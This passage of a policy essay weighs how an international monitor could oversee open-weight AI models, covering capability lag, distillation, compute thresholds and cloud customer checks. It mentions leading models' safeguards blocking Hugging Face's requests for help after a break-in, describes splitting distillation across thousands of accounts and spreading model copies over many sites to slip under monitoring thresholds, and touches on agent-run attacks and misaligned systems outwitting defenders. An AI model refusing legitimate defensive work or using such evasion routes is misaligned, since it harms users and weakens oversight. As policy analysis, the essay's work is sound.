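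The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. They also measure the gap in hindsight, as the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. A government preparing its defences wants to know how long it will be before an open model matches today's best closed one. The essay *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes the two. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same threshold 4.3 months later, but nobody could have known that figure in September. AISI likewise warned that its result did not predict when open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April 2026.

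An early answer came in September. The House report says that an American developer found GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The unnamed developer competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and matching Mythos Preview at one task doesn't make GLM-5.3 its equal overall. Still, anyone planning on a lag of a year or more would have been badly wrong about this task.

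These comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier than they appear. The comparisons also mostly cover Chinese models. Meta released a strong American open model, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it behind two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A US rule on releases would therefore miss the most capable open models.

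### Chinese models in American companies

The House report, published on 20 November 2026, concludes that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Its examples are Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb's assistant, based on a model from Alibaba, handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

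Airbnb runs its versions on computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so customs officers and export regulators had no sale to notice. The two committees spent seven months on document requests, briefings and closed meetings to learn how and why companies were adopting the models. An international monitor without the power to demand documents would probably learn less.

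The committees' Republican chairmen compare the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on China and hidden security flaws. An international monitor would look for different dangers, and a chatbot that helps someone change a booking is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A monitor that tried to register every such use would collect mostly harmless cases.

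### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap partly by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major developers hid behind proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted this way.

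Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the agencies are right about the false accounts, they are good evidence that the companies broke the rules, but not of how much of the progress came from distillation.

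Bulk collection of a model's answers is hard to stop because the work can be spread over many accounts. Suppose a developer wants 100 billion tokens of answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which would cost $5 million at $50 per million tokens. If it used 10,000 accounts, each would buy ten million tokens for $500, an unremarkable bill for a small business. To detect this, Anthropic would have to notice that questions from different accounts were related.

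Distillation also weakens two protections that monitoring plans rely on. Guarding a model's weights against theft does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. And if distillation reduces the compute needed to train a capable model, fewer capable models will exceed a training-compute threshold. American companies could protect themselves by keeping their best models for internal use, but outsiders find that kind of deployment the hardest to monitor.

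### One copy and a thousand copies

GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October. It has about 743 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models. Each weight is a number that takes up about one byte in the standard version, so the weights need roughly 743 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights and the text the model is working on.

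The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same peak speed, so the two can count as equal under a limit on computing capacity. The prices and power figures below are earlier estimates for H100s, scaled up.

| | One copy of GLM-5.3 | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | 8 | 8,000 |
| Approximate price of chips | $250,000 | $250 million |
| Approximate power | 8 kilowatts | 8 megawatts |
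| MIRI's draft treaty, which monitors clusters above 16 H100s | Exempt | Covered |
| Licence for data centres proposed by Trager and colleagues, above about 1,000 chips | Exempt | Covered if in one data centre |
| Satellite search that found every site above 10 megawatts | Far too small | Slightly too small to rely on |

A single copy would therefore escape even MIRI's treaty, the strictest of these plans, and so would two copies on 16 chips. The thousand copies would be much easier to find if they were all in one building. But separate copies of a finished model don't need the fast connection that chips in a training run usually share, so someone could put two copies at each of 500 sites and coordinate them over the internet. A treaty could define these sites as one networked cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they belonged together.

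One copy can also do several jobs at once. vLLM's suggested starting limit for a server with eight newer B200 chips is 32 simultaneous requests. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent always had a request running, 22 such servers, with 176 chips in total, could run them all. This is only a rough comparison, since agents spend some time waiting for other programs and OpenAI's models may have been more capable than GLM-5.3. Still, it suggests that an attack involving hundreds of agents could run in a data centre far below the proposed licensing threshold.

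Rules based on training compute may miss the models as well. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, three open models released between December 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about half the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a small fraction of California's threshold. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would have to examine the model first.

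### International checks before release

If nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights, the obvious response is to test it first. Z.ai did a little of this voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model afterwards.

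An international check would have to be stricter. Testers should try to remove the safeguards before measuring what the model can do, because some users will. They would have to allow for better tools that others might later build around it. They would also need authority to delay or prevent a release, because a warning about a model that anyone can download would mostly help attackers choose which model to use.

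Neither of the two leading governments has such a system. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the US plan for voluntary review of advanced models was to exempt open ones. The government still had not published its framework in October, and Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework would prevent American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If so, the framework could obstruct an international test as well as fail to require one.

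China's position is also unsettled. Xi called for open source in a July 2026 speech but also asked for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as an old pattern in which Beijing insists on both aims and has not yet decided how to balance them. Officials also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that month about limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Such limits might slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but their purpose would be to protect Chinese technology, and Beijing could apply them without telling anyone what its tests had found.

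To check open-weight models before release, an international monitor would have to act as a licensing body with authority over every capable developer. If even one developer published a dangerous model, users everywhere could download it, however careful the other developers were.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Most people who want to run a thousand copies of a model would rent the chips. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should identify their largest AI customers and report suspicious ones, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have made American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. Its special reporting duty for AI covered people who trained large models but not those who ran finished ones.

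To cover open-weight models, the checks would have to extend to inference. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, a copy of GLM-5.3 running on eight of them costs $24 an hour. A thousand copies cost $24,000 an hour, or about $17 million for a 30-day month, and a cloud company can reasonably ask questions before accepting an order that large. But a threshold low enough to catch a single copy would also catch many start-ups and university laboratories.

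Providers also learn little from identity checks about what a customer is doing. They could inspect the computation, but customers would then lose much of the privacy that attracts companies to open models. Criminals could use stolen accounts or front companies, and anyone who owned a server would avoid the checks altogether. Identity checks are most useful against large operations that need chips quickly and cannot buy them unnoticed.

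A monitor could make this reply work across borders by setting a common minimum for customer checks and auditing whether countries enforce it, as the Financial Action Task Force does for banks. It could also compare providers' reports to find customers who split large orders. A customer who rented 400 chips from each of 20 providers would have enough for the thousand copies, but each provider would see only a medium-sized order. Providers would have to share customer information, which many governments would be reluctant to let a foreign body see.

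### Using the months of warning

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast they work. Suppose a closed model can find a serious flaw in hospital software in April, and an open model can do so six months later. If the supplier takes two months to fix the flaw and the slowest hospitals take another eight to install the update, those hospitals will spend four months exposed to attackers using the open model.

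Publishing a security fix can help attackers. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases. Epoch AI put the cost at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies may therefore have to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it, whatever governments decide about open weights.

For open-weight models, the monitor would work much like a disease surveillance agency. It would regularly test closed and open models, estimate when a dangerous ability was likely to become freely available, and warn the least prepared countries and industries. This work could begin without a treaty, but the monitor would need early access to the best closed models, and poorer countries would need help to act on its warnings.

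### Resilience or restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should centre on such defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue against "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including bans on open weights. The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so governments would have to police more and more people to enforce the limits. If the limits worked, people would depend on a few companies, and one failure could affect everyone.

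Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model is the right place to stop misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank may be able to. They prefer to build resilience by strengthening many separate defences, so that society can absorb failures and recover. They support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and wider use of AI by defenders, and they regard competition from open models as a source of resilience.

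The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to the case for open-weight models. Axios reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, according to The Next Web. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art, though his company sells competing closed models. The House report says an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to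 breach several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in the autumn of 2026.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, as they did with electricity and the internet. Their case is strongest for dangers such as fraud and ordinary hacking, where defenders can learn from many small attacks. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a new pathogen, because vaccinating people takes time and the first successful attack might kill so many people that no response could count as a recovery. This kind of resilience also would not be enough against the misaligned systems Karnofsky fears if those systems could outwit the defenders.

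A monitor built on their view would collect reports from victims such as banks, hospitals and power companies, rather than try to find every copy of a model, and would share defences with every country. Victims notice an attack whether or not anyone can identify who is running the model. Papadatos' view requires a body that can refuse a release and governments willing to enforce the refusal. The two approaches could coexist if the restrictions covered only a short list of abilities, such as designing pathogens, and left most open models alone. Even then, China would have to agree, because most of the best open models now come from there.
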